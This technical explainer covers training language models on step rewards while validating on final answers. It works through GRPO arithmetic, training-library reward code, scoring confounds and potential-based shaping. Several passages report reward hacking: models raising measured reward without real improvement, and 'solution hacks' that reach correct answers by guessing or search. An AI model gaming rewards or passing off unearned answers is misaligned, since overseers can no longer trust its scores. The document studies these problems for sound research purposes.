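# Training on step rewards while validating only the final answer

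## What does it mean to train on step rewards and validate on final answers?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, mostly on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes an attempt, a rule or another model gives it a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to increase the reward.

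Many developers train a model on one score and judge its progress by another. During training, the model earns credit for good intermediate steps as well as for a correct final answer. The developers also validate the model by periodically running it on problems it does not train on and counting only correct final answers. This mismatch does not confuse the model, at least not directly, as a small example shows.

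### One problem, scored two ways

Ana buys four pens at 3 dollars each and a notebook at 5 dollars, and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? The pens cost 12 dollars, the total is 17, and the change is 3.

In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of policy, because it amounts to a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. Given the same question four times, it will usually write four different solutions. Each complete attempt, from prompt to final answer, is a rollout. Suppose these are the four:

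| Rollout | Steps | Outcome reward | Sum of step rewards | Shaped reward (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12; 12 + 5 = 17; 20 − 17 = 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 × 3 = 12; 12 + 5 = 17; 20 − 17 = 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 + 3 = 7; 7 + 5 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 × 3 = 14; 14 + 5 = 17; 20 − 17 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it is the same for A and D, even though D contains two mistakes that cancel. A step reward, or process reward, scores an intermediate step. Here each line earns 1 if its arithmetic is right and it yields the quantity the problem calls for. A person could score a three-line sum, but training may involve millions of steps, so the scores usually come from a rule or a process reward model (PRM), a learned model that scores each step and can itself be wrong.

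Reward shaping means adding extra terms to the task reward to speed up or steer learning. The shaped reward is the outcome reward plus the step rewards multiplied by the shaping weight, λ. The same four rollouts have an average shaped reward of 1.25 and an average outcome reward of 0.5, which means 50% are correct.

### The two objectives

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set the matter out formally. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the aim is a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over the whole response. With an outcome reward, every term in that sum is zero until the last token. With step rewards, a number arrives at the last token of each step. A developer who combines the two is maximising

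J_train = E[R_out + λ Σ r_t]

where R_out is the outcome reward, r_t is the reward for step t, and E stands for the average over problems and rollouts. Validation estimates

J_val = E[R_out]

The training objective and final-answer validation can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy always writes solution B, and another writes C half the time and D the other half. With λ at 0.5, the first has a J_train of 1 and the second 0.75, so training favours the first. Validation favours the second, because its final answer is right half the time and the first policy's never is.

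Even with λ at zero, the two averages would not be quite the same quantity, because they cover different problems and often use different sampling methods. For example, the *Config Explanation* for verl, a widely used training library, shows that by default the model samples tokens at random during training but always picks the most likely token during validation.

### How a reward becomes an update

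Most of this training uses the policy gradient. The algorithm samples rollouts and computes, for each one, the small parameter change that would make that exact text more probable. It multiplies each change by the rollout's reward and applies the average. Text with a high reward becomes more probable, and because probabilities must sum to one, other text becomes less probable.

Raw rewards make a noisy guide, since on an easy problem every rollout scores well. So the algorithm usually replaces the reward with an advantage, meaning how much better the rollout did than some baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced with the model DeepSeekMath, takes its baseline from the other rollouts for the same problem. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for another common library, gives the formula for rollout i as

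A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the rollout up and a negative one pushes it down.

With outcome rewards alone, the four solutions above get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. With the shaped rewards they get +1.39, −0.28, −1.39 and +0.28. The update still favours D over B, but less than a third as strongly. At λ = 1, B and D both get an advantage of zero. Above 1, B's advantage is positive and D's is negative, so training makes the wrong solution B more likely and the right answer in D less likely. If all four answers had been wrong, λ would have cancelled out of the formula and had no effect on the advantages.

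Validation does not change the model's parameters. The program generates solutions, scores them, logs the averages and returns to training, without computing an advantage or a gradient. For example, the validation routine in *Source code for verl_omni.trainer.diffusion.ray_diffusion_trainer* (2026), from verl-omni, a sister library of verl for image-generating models, ends by returning a table of metrics. If two training runs were identical, including their random seeds, except that only one counted step rewards in its validation score, the two models would have the same parameters after a thousand updates.

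The mismatch can still matter in three ways. First, people may misread the scores, for instance by taking the gap between 1.25 and 0.5 for a failure to generalise. Second, the step reward may change what the model learns during training. This could be an improvement or reward hacking, where the model raises the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. Telling which requires an outcome-only control, a model trained identically but without the step reward. Third, people use the validation score to decide when to stop a run, which settings to prefer, and which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to keep when they delete the rest.

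### Why teams do it

Step rewards are useful in training because a weak model rarely gets a hard problem right. Suppose it succeeds once in a hundred attempts and the algorithm samples eight rollouts per problem. About 92% of the groups will then contain no right answer. Every rollout in such a group gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The problem is common enough that Hugging Face logs the share of rollouts in groups where all rewards are equal. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to a variant of GRPO, describes one remedy, which is to discard these groups and sample more problems until there are enough useful groups. Step rewards are another remedy. They give a wrong solution with two good lines a higher reward than a wrong solution with none, so the model can start learning before it produces its first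 right answer.

Step rewards also help with credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a long attempt helped or hurt the result. Pan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this to sparse rewards that arrive only at the end. Under outcome rewards, solution B gets an advantage of −1 on all three of its lines, even though the first two are correct.

It still makes sense to validate on the final answer alone. The answer is often what the team cares about, and checking it against a known solution takes little compute, while running a PRM over every validation step takes much more. PRM scores would also be a poor measure here because the model was trained to raise scores from that same PRM. A high score might reflect good reasoning, or the model might only have learned what the PRM scores highly.

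### How training software specifies the reward

In practice, somebody writes λ and r_t into a program, and their place in the code determines which scores include them. verl, ByteDance's open-source library, is a good example. *Reward Loop*, Ding's February 2026 page on verl's default reward code, allows for a rule (such as matching the answer against the known one), a reward model that outputs a score, a reward model that writes a judgement from which code extracts a score, and mixtures of these.

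A user who wants a custom reward writes a function that takes the dataset name, the solution text, the correct answer and a field for extra information. It returns either a single score or several named numbers, one of which is the score. A reward manager applies the function to each rollout. The simplest manager in verl (2024), called "naive", puts the score on the last token of the solution and zero on all the others, and keeps any other named numbers for the log. A step reward computed in this function therefore reaches the algorithm only as part of a single total, as in the worked example. The user needs more than this manager to assign credit at the end of each step.

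Extra terms can enter at either of these two places. verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset* shows an example of the first in the built-in reward function for GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the required format earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0. The 0.1 is a format bonus that rewards the model for putting its answer where the checking program can find it, so a model with no right answers can have an average reward of 0.1.

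A manager called "dapo" applies the length penalty at the second place. According to the code in verl's *Recipe*, it takes the number of tokens by which a solution exceeds an expected length, divides it by the size of a buffer zone, multiplies by a penalty factor, and subtracts the result from the reward. With the lengths in NVIDIA's example settings (a maximum of 20,480 tokens, of which the last 4,096 form the buffer) and a factor of 1, the penalty begins after 16,384 tokens, and a solution of 18,432 tokens loses half a point whether or not it is right.

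In verl, validation has only partly been a clean check of the answer. verl's *PPO Example Architecture*, an older description of the main script, shows two reward managers, one for training and one for validation, with a comment that validation always uses the "function-based RM" (reward model). A run that trained on a learned reward model was therefore validated with a rule. But the two managers were identical except for how many sample solutions they printed, so a step bonus inside the reward function counted in both the training and validation scores.

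Later code supports the same conclusion. In version 0.5, the loader in *Source code for verl.trainer.ppo.reward* (Barroyer, 2025) reads the user's function from a single configuration entry, with no separate entry for validation. In 2026, verl-omni's validation routine took its score from the general reward code. Its main metric was "acc" (accuracy) if the user's function returned a number by that name, and otherwise the reward, including any bonuses. Since verl-omni borrows its metric code from verl, the main library probably behaves the same way, though anyone relying on this should check their installed version.

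A team that trains with step rewards in verl may therefore have to set up outcome-only validation itself, which is simple to do. The reward function can return the total reward, including the step terms, as the score and the final-answer result alone as "acc". Or it can check the dataset name, which it receives with every problem, and leave out the step terms for the validation set.

Other libraries handle this differently. Hugging Face's trainer, for example, lets the user supply several reward functions, each with a weight, so λ is an explicit setting. It logs each function's average as well as the weighted sum, during both training and evaluation. The validation total therefore includes the step rewards, but the outcome reward also has its own curve.

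In NVIDIA's NeMo RL, validation "accuracy" is not always the share of correct answers. Until December 2025 it was the share of rollouts with a reward of exactly 1. Then an NVIDIA developer, alexandery-nvidia (2025), in *fix*, redefined it as the mean reward to handle rewards other than 0 and 1. An automated reviewer objected that users might now see an accuracy of 5.2 or −0.3 and suggested another name, but the change was merged unchanged. The two definitions agree when every reward is 0 or 1. For the four solutions above, the true accuracy is 50%, but with their shaped rewards the old definition would give 25%, counting only B, which is wrong, and the new one would give 1.25.

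Like step rewards, format bonuses and length penalties, a penalty for drifting from the starting model may exist only in training. This penalty is common, and developers measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gauges how far one set of probabilities is from another. verl can subtract the penalty from the reward or put it into the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises. Either way it affects what the model learns, but it lowers the training reward curve only when it is subtracted from the reward. Both options are off by default, and Hugging Face likewise gives the penalty a weight of zero, citing several studies that found it unnecessary for GRPO. NeMo RL can also rescale rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, in which case a model that is right half the time has an average training reward of zero.

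## What can go wrong when training and validation scores are compared?

Suppose the training score is 0.70 and the validation score is 0.48. The two scores come from different problems and different scoring rules, so the curves alone cannot show how much of the 0.22 gap is a failure to generalise.

### Separating the problems from the scoring rule

A team can separate them by scoring both sets of problems with both rules. It takes one checkpoint, has it solve a sample of training problems and a sample of held-out problems under the same settings, and computes the shaped reward and the outcome reward for every solution. The figures in this example are invented:

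| | Training problems | Held-out problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Answer accuracy | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Difference | 0.18 | 0.18 | |

The usual training and validation curves show only the top left and bottom right cells, which differ by 0.22. The score drops by 0.04 from the top left to the top right, where only the problems change, and by another 0.18 from the top right to the bottom right, where only the scoring rule changes. Generalisation therefore accounts for 0.04 of the naive gap, and the scoring rule accounts for the rest.

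The 0.18 is the average weighted step reward, so its size depends on λ. If the team doubled λ and rescored the same solutions, the shaped rewards would become 0.88 and 0.84 and the naive gap would grow to 0.40, with no change in the model. With 500 problems in each set, the 0.04 difference would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the true difference could easily be zero.

The order of the two changes often matters, though it doesn't in this example. Suppose the held-out accuracy were 0.40 and the other three cells stayed the same. If the problems change first, generalisation seems to account for 0.04 of the drop in score and the rule for 0.26. If the rule changes first, the rule accounts for 0.18 and generalisation for 0.12. Both splits are correct. They differ because the model's good steps carry over to new problems better than its right answers do. When this happens, the team should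 report the loss on new problems under each rule, 0.04 for the shaped reward and 0.12 for accuracy. It will usually care most about the loss in accuracy.

Collecting the missing scores usually takes little compute. The team can log the final-answer result separately during training, and even with a PRM, it only needs to score the steps of a few hundred validation solutions occasionally.

The mix of training problems can also shift during a run, or differ between runs. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) warns against comparing training reward across its methods, because some of them give the model guidance from a teacher on each problem, and the reward rises with the amount of guidance. Validation is always unguided. In *SLAI T-Rex-V2*, Xuhui Chen, Sihang Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write optimisation programs. One of their variants made fewer attempts at problems the model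 had solved every time on its previous visit, and used the saved attempts on the others. This harder mix lowered its average training reward, which ended at 0.701, against 0.783 for standard training, but the two models' final validation accuracies were almost the same, at 48.9% and 48.0%.

### A mismatch that helped

A training reward on a different scale from the validation score is a poor guide to accuracy, but it can still be the better reward to train on. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) found both in one experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained the 0.8-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions using a Wikipedia search tool. The model writes a query, reads the passages that come back, and then searches again or answers. The training questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that each require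 two to four linked facts. They used GRPO with five rollouts per question. They trained with each of three rewards on the same three random seeds (numbers that fix the order of the data and the random sampling), for nine runs in total, and kept everything else the same.

All three rewards scored only the final answer, so the experiment is about shaping the answer score and applies to step rewards only by analogy.

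The first reward was exact match, which is 1 if the answer agrees with a reference answer word for word and 0 otherwise. The second was token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Leiden University" and the model writes "University of Leiden", exact match gives 0 and token F1 gives 0.8. The third reward was token F1, except that an answer sharing no words with the reference still gets 0.1 if the rollout has the right format.

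Jayadas and colleagues tested every saved checkpoint on 51,713 held-out questions from seven benchmarks and ranked the runs by exact match, so only the first reward was the same as the validation metric.

| | Exact match | Token F1 | Token F1 with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward early in training | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Peak training reward, seed 44 | 0.216 | 0.314 | 0.358 |
| Peak exact-match rate in training, seed 44 | 21.6% | 21.9% | 20.5% |
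| Held-out exact match by step 180, seed 42 | 30.1% | 31.3% | 32.2% |
| Held-out exact match by step 180, seed 43 | 26.4% | 28.3% | 29.2% |
| Held-out exact match by step 180, seed 44 | 24.9% | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| Aborted rollouts on held-out multi-fact questions | 22.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |

Early in training, the three models had exact-match rates between 4.5% and 4.8%, but their rewards differed by a factor of 2.5, solely because of the partial credit and the floor. At seed 44, the run with the highest peak reward had the lowest peak exact-match rate. Those peak rates were within 1.4 percentage points of each other, so they are no evidence that the floor did harm, but nobody could have used the reward curves to rank the runs by accuracy.

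Using different problems for training and validation can hide a gap between the scores as well as create one. In the token F1 run at seed 44, the training reward peaked at 0.314, while the best checkpoint scored 35.2% on the held-out questions. Most of the held-out benchmarks are easier than MuSiQue, and on MuSiQue's own held-out questions the same checkpoint scored only 16.1%. Comparing 0.314 with 35.2% would therefore misleadingly suggest that the model did better on new problems than on familiar ones.

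At step 180, the latest point that all nine runs reached, the runs trained on exact match had the lowest held-out exact match at every seed, though every run still scored far above the untrained model's 9.2%. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the exact-match reward gave GRPO too little to learn from. If about 4.5% of rollouts are right, about 79% of groups of five will contain no right answer (0.955 to the fifth power), and more if some questions are harder than others. The model learns nothing from those groups under exact match, while token F1 can still distinguish a near miss from nonsense. This explanation is still a hypothesis because the team did not log how much rewards varied within groups, but it fits the size of the gradients, which were smallest under exact match at all three seeds.

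The exact-match models lost points because more of their rollouts aborted. An aborted rollout reaches its turn limit or gives no readable answer, and it scores zero. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the most successful number for all three rewards, the exact-match models were right 38.6% of the time, against 37.8% for token F1 and 34.1% with the floor. These figures cover different questions for each reward, so the comparison is rough, but the exact-match models do not seem to have answered worse when they finished. Exact match gives a finished wrong answer the same zero as an unfinished one, so finishing raises the reward only when the answer is right. The other two rewards often give partial credit for a wrong answer, which encourages the model to finish.

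A reward that differs from the validation metric can produce a better model by that metric, but this experiment cannot show how often it will. It covers one small model, one training dataset and three seeds. If the rewards made no difference, a reward named in advance would still come last at all three seeds with a probability of 1/27, or about 0.037, and the probability that any of the three rewards would do so is 0.11. Step 180 is only 58% of one pass through the data, and several runs were still improving. At seed 44 the exact-match run later climbed to 31.8%, just above the best score of the run with the floor, so the exact-match reward may only be slow to start. The team also picked the best checkpoints using the same questions it reported scores on, which inflates all the scores. Groups larger than five might have fixed the problem without partial credit. Jayadas and colleagues also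 cite an experiment on models of 3 billion parameters and up that had the opposite result, because models trained on token F1 stopped giving final answers.

### What a final-answer score misses

Solution D in the first worked example reached the right change through two mistakes that cancelled out, but earned full marks. Scoring both sets of problems with both rules does not solve this, because D still counts as correct in the accuracy row wherever it appears. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models get credit for answers they have not properly derived.

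They call this a solution hack. The answer is right, but at an essential step the model has used a shortcut, such as guessing or numerical search, instead of the reasoning that the problem is meant to test. Unlike "reward hacking", the term describes a single solution, regardless of how the model was trained. In one of their examples, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that the percentage fitted, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its solution didn't rule them out.

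Other cases are more debatable. A model was asked to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root of the product, tested nearby odd numbers, and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of using number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the answer must be correct if the product matches. Whether the solution deserves credit depends on what one thinks the problem is for.

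The main set contains 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and harder research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions as hacked or clean. Ren and colleagues used 180 of these labels to refine the instructions for a panel of three AI judges, and kept the rest for testing. The panel receives the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer, and decides by majority vote. No model judges its own solutions.

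The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to the hardest set. Among correct answers in the main set, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues also report a derivation-adjusted accuracy, which counts only answers that are correct and not flagged:

| Model | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Correct answers flagged |
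|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first of the eleven models by plain accuracy but third by adjusted accuracy. A team choosing between checkpoints could see their ranking change in the same way, but not if it scored only the final answers.

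However, the judges missed 39% of the hacks in the expert-labelled solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues treat their hack rates as lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, but about a third of the solutions in that sample were hacks. With the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses in any set where fewer than about 30% were hacks, and most of the stronger models have flagged rates below that. Still, when the team used the expert labels to correct the rates from an earlier version of the judge, the estimates rose in all three subjects. The problem seems real, but the figures for individual models are rough.

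Answer-only validation might undervalue a useful step reward, as a further experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests. They gave three of the models instructions not to take shortcuts. The strictest version required a model to name its method first, mark any guessed step, and decline to answer if a key step was a guess. The share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, from 41.5% to 33.3%, but adjusted accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If a step reward had the same effect, a team that checked only final answers would see the 8.2-point loss and might drop the reward.

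Checking each step for errors would also miss some shortcuts, because a numerical search can be correct at every step and still avoid the reasoning that the problem is meant to test. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on correct answers, it passed 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagged errors in 53.0% of the clean ones. They conjecture that training on final answers encourages shortcuts, but they trained no models, so their results do not show whether step rewards would reduce hacks or faulty steps.

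### Prompts, decoding and token limits

Comparing both sets under both rules works only if the model solves all the problems under the same conditions. Training and validation often differ in the prompt, the token limit and decoding (the method of choosing each token), and any of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of the reward. Many of them are routine. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025), for instance, keeps verl's default of greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

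Chen and colleagues' optimisation model is the clearest example. They trained it first in a chat format and then in a thinking format, where the model reasons at length before answering. At the end of the first stage, it solved 46.6% of the validation problems. They then tested the same weights on the same problems with the thinking template and its scoring code, and the model solved 33.1%. Of its 354 responses, 98 reached the 16,384-token limit before the reasoning ended, and the scoring code rejected them without checking any program. After 40 more updates, the model solved 49.4%. If the team had also introduced a step reward at the switch, the 13.6-point fall would have been blamed on the reward, even though it happened without any training, and the recovery might have been credited to the reward too.

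Scores can differ even when settings are identical. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues started four runs from the same weights and tested each before its first update, using greedy decoding. The scores ranged from 33.9% to 40.1%. Their model passes each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and tiny rounding differences between processors can change which ones it uses. A six-point difference between a run with step rewards and one without could therefore have existed before training began.

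The effects of decoding and reward are hard to separate in one of those four runs, which used a variant that made every attempt in a group less likely if all of them failed. Late in the run, the training reward was still rising while validation accuracy fell from a peak of 47.2% to 44.4%. The training reward was computed on randomly sampled solutions, and it scored a program that ran but gave the wrong result above one that did not run. Validation used greedy decoding and counted only solved problems. Chen and colleagues think both differences contributed. Separating their effects would require scoring randomly sampled validation solutions with both rules.

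A change of settings can reverse a result. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a 14-billion-parameter model tested on a mathematics competition from 2024. With greedy decoding, training seemed to raise the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%, or from three correct answers to eight out of 30, but Verma attributes most of that gain to how the script extracted answers. With thinking mode on, which is how people normally use the model, accuracy fell from 45.8% before training to 22.2% after it. In another of Verma's tests, a limit of 512 tokens cut off so much reasoning that a trained model looked broken. With thinking off, a limit of 2,048 tokens and stricter answer extraction, it scored 90.5%, one point above the model it started from. Verma's rule is to test the trained model and its baseline with the same script.

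Larger comparisons have found similar effects. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Changing top-p, which limits sampling to the likelier tokens, moved it by up to 8 points, as did running the same model on different hardware. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so a single answer shifts the score by about 3 points. Larger validation sets should be steadier. For sets this small, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) reports that limiting the prompt and response to a combined 4,096 tokens substantially lowered the measured accuracy of models that reason at length.

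A step reward can also cause such a problem by making solutions longer. If the model earns something for every good step, it may write more steps, and some solutions that would have ended correctly will now hit the validation limit. Accuracy then falls, though the reasoning may be no worse. To check, the team can raise the limit and run the same checkpoint again. If accuracy recovers, truncation caused the drop. The team can test the prompt and the temperature in the same way, keeping the checkpoint fixed, changing one setting at a time, and generating new solutions each time. To test a change in the scoring rule, it can simply rescore the solutions it has saved.

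## When does adding a step reward leave the best policy unchanged?

A step reward can also change which behaviour training favours. In the standard example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

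*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the problem with a numerical example. An agent loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point. An agent that repeats this forever collects more points than an agent that reaches the goal. If each move back also subtracts an extra 3 points, the round trip loses 2 points, the same as without the bonus.

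### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s', add the reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, which makes F equal to the rise in potential.

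Over a rollout that passes through the states s_0 to s_N, these rewards add up to

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes. Φ(s_0) belongs to the prompt, which the model does not choose. If Φ is also zero wherever a rollout ends, then on any given set of problems

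E[R_out + Σ F] = E[R_out] − E[Φ(s_0)]

The last term is the same for every policy, so the shaped reward ranks all policies in the same order as the outcome reward, and the best policy stays the best. Preserving the full order is useful because training rarely finds the best policy. *HarnessMDP* (2026) states the theorem in this form for a controller that steers a language-model agent, but sets the potential to zero in all its experiments.

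A more general proof also covers tasks that never end. Let Q*(s, a) be the largest expected sum of rewards the agent can get after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that sum into the next reward and the best that can follow:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s', a')]

where the maximum is over the next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets:

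Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

To apply the theorem to the pen problem, let Φ be a rough estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer: 0.2 for the question alone, 0.5 after a correct first line, 0.8 once the solution reaches the total of 17 dollars, 0.1 if it has gone wrong, and 0 at the end.

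| Rollout | Potentials | Step rewards | Sum | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | −0.1, 0, −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0 | −0.1, +0.7, −0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Every rollout loses 0.2, so the GRPO advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as with outcome rewards alone. The shaping therefore has no effect if the software adds the step rewards into a single total for each rollout.

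To get any benefit, the algorithm has to credit each line only with the rewards that arrive from that line onwards. For solution B those sums are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8, which puts most of the blame on the third line, where the mistake is. For C they are −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, which puts most of the blame on the first line, where C's mistake is. In general, each line gets R_out minus the potential just before it, so the potential is a baseline that varies from line to line. Klassen points out that learning would be easy if Φ(s) were the best expected reward obtainable from s. Nobody knows that value in advance, but a good potential should approximate it.

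### The last state

Potential-based step rewards can change the best policy if the potential isn't zero where a rollout ends, which is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ at 1 and a starting potential of zero, the agent gets a total of 1,000 for reaching the first state and 110 for reaching the second, so it learns to prefer the state with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops, including at a step limit, solves the problem.

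For language models, the end condition is the only one that matters. The state is all the text so far, so only one path leads to it. Any step reward that depends only on the text therefore already has the potential form, with Φ(s) defined as the sum of the step rewards on the way to s. A plain sum of PRM scores fails the theorem's conditions only because this potential isn't zero at the end. To meet the end condition, the last step's reward would have to cancel the sum of the earlier rewards. With the step scores from the first worked example, solution B's rewards would be 1, 1 and −2.

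### What the theorem leaves open

A step reward can leave the best policy unchanged and still change the policy that training reaches. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that learn a value for each action, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose starting values include the potential. A misleading potential therefore acts as a bad starting point, which can take a lot of training to unlearn. If training stops after a thousand updates, runs with and without shaping may produce quite different models.

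The potential must also not depend on the policy. It may change over time, as the course notes *Reward Shaping* explain, citing a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a reward that has the right form but falls outside the theorem. An agent predicts its next observation, and Φ is the accuracy of that prediction. The step rewards telescope to λ times the difference between the last accuracy and the first, and the policy influences both. This can distort the total reward by at most λ, but training with GRPO still failed.

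Many systems don't try to use the potential form. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that bad outputs can change the optimal policy in Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model designs the reward. Its own method instead asks a language model for a potential between 0 and 1. Malformed scores can still violate the potential form, and the paper recommends monitoring them if they exceed about 1%.

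### How small must an ordinary step reward be?

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. Developers of language models can usually assume more, because they know that the outcome reward is 0 or 1 and that a solution has a limited number of steps.

Suppose a wrong solution can collect step rewards of at most M, and a right one collects at least m. The best wrong solution then scores λM and the worst right one scores 1 + λm. No wrong solution can outscore a right one if

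λ(M − m) < 1

If each step earns between 0 and 1 and no solution has more than T steps, it is enough for λ to be below 1/T. With a maximum of 50 steps, that means λ below 0.02. If the developer averages the step scores instead of adding them, any λ below 1 is enough, regardless of the solution's length.

This condition guarantees that the best policy always gives the right answer if the model can learn to solve every problem, but it guarantees much less if the model can't. In the pen problem, a wrong solution can earn at most 2 for its steps, since three good lines lead to the right answer, and a right solution can earn as little as 0, so any λ below 0.5 satisfies the condition. At λ = 0.4, solution D, which is right, scores 1.4, and solution B, which is wrong, scores 0.8. But always writing B still earns a higher average reward (0.8) than writing C and D equally often (0.7), so training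 still pushes the model toward B, as it did at λ = 0.5.

A policy with the highest shaped reward can be less accurate than the most accurate policy by at most λT, because its step rewards, which total at most λT, must make up the difference. To keep the possible loss under one percentage point with 50 steps, λ would have to be below 0.0002. Even with such a small weight, the step reward can still affect training, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify it.

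*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gets a similar separation without this limit on λ by giving its extra reward only to correct answers. Every correct answer earns at least a fixed base reward, and a wrong one earns nothing. But a format penalty applies to both, so a correct answer could still score below a wrong one if its penalty exceeded the base reward.

### Correcting the scores of a process reward model

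A developer can alter the PRM's scores so that they no longer affect which policy is optimal, rather than shrink them. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapted two methods to do this in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*. They assume that γ is 1, each new state follows deterministically from the text the model writes, and the algorithm has the complete rollout before it computes the rewards.

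Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts a rollout's average step score from each of its step scores. For solution B, scores of 1, 1 and 0 become +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3. The corrected scores always sum to zero, so each rollout's total reward equals its outcome reward and every policy keeps its rank. However, GRM can only compare steps within a rollout. Solution A, with three good lines, and solution C, with three bad ones, both get zero for every step. Like any shaping whose sum is constant, GRM has no effect if the software adds up the step rewards before computing the advantage.

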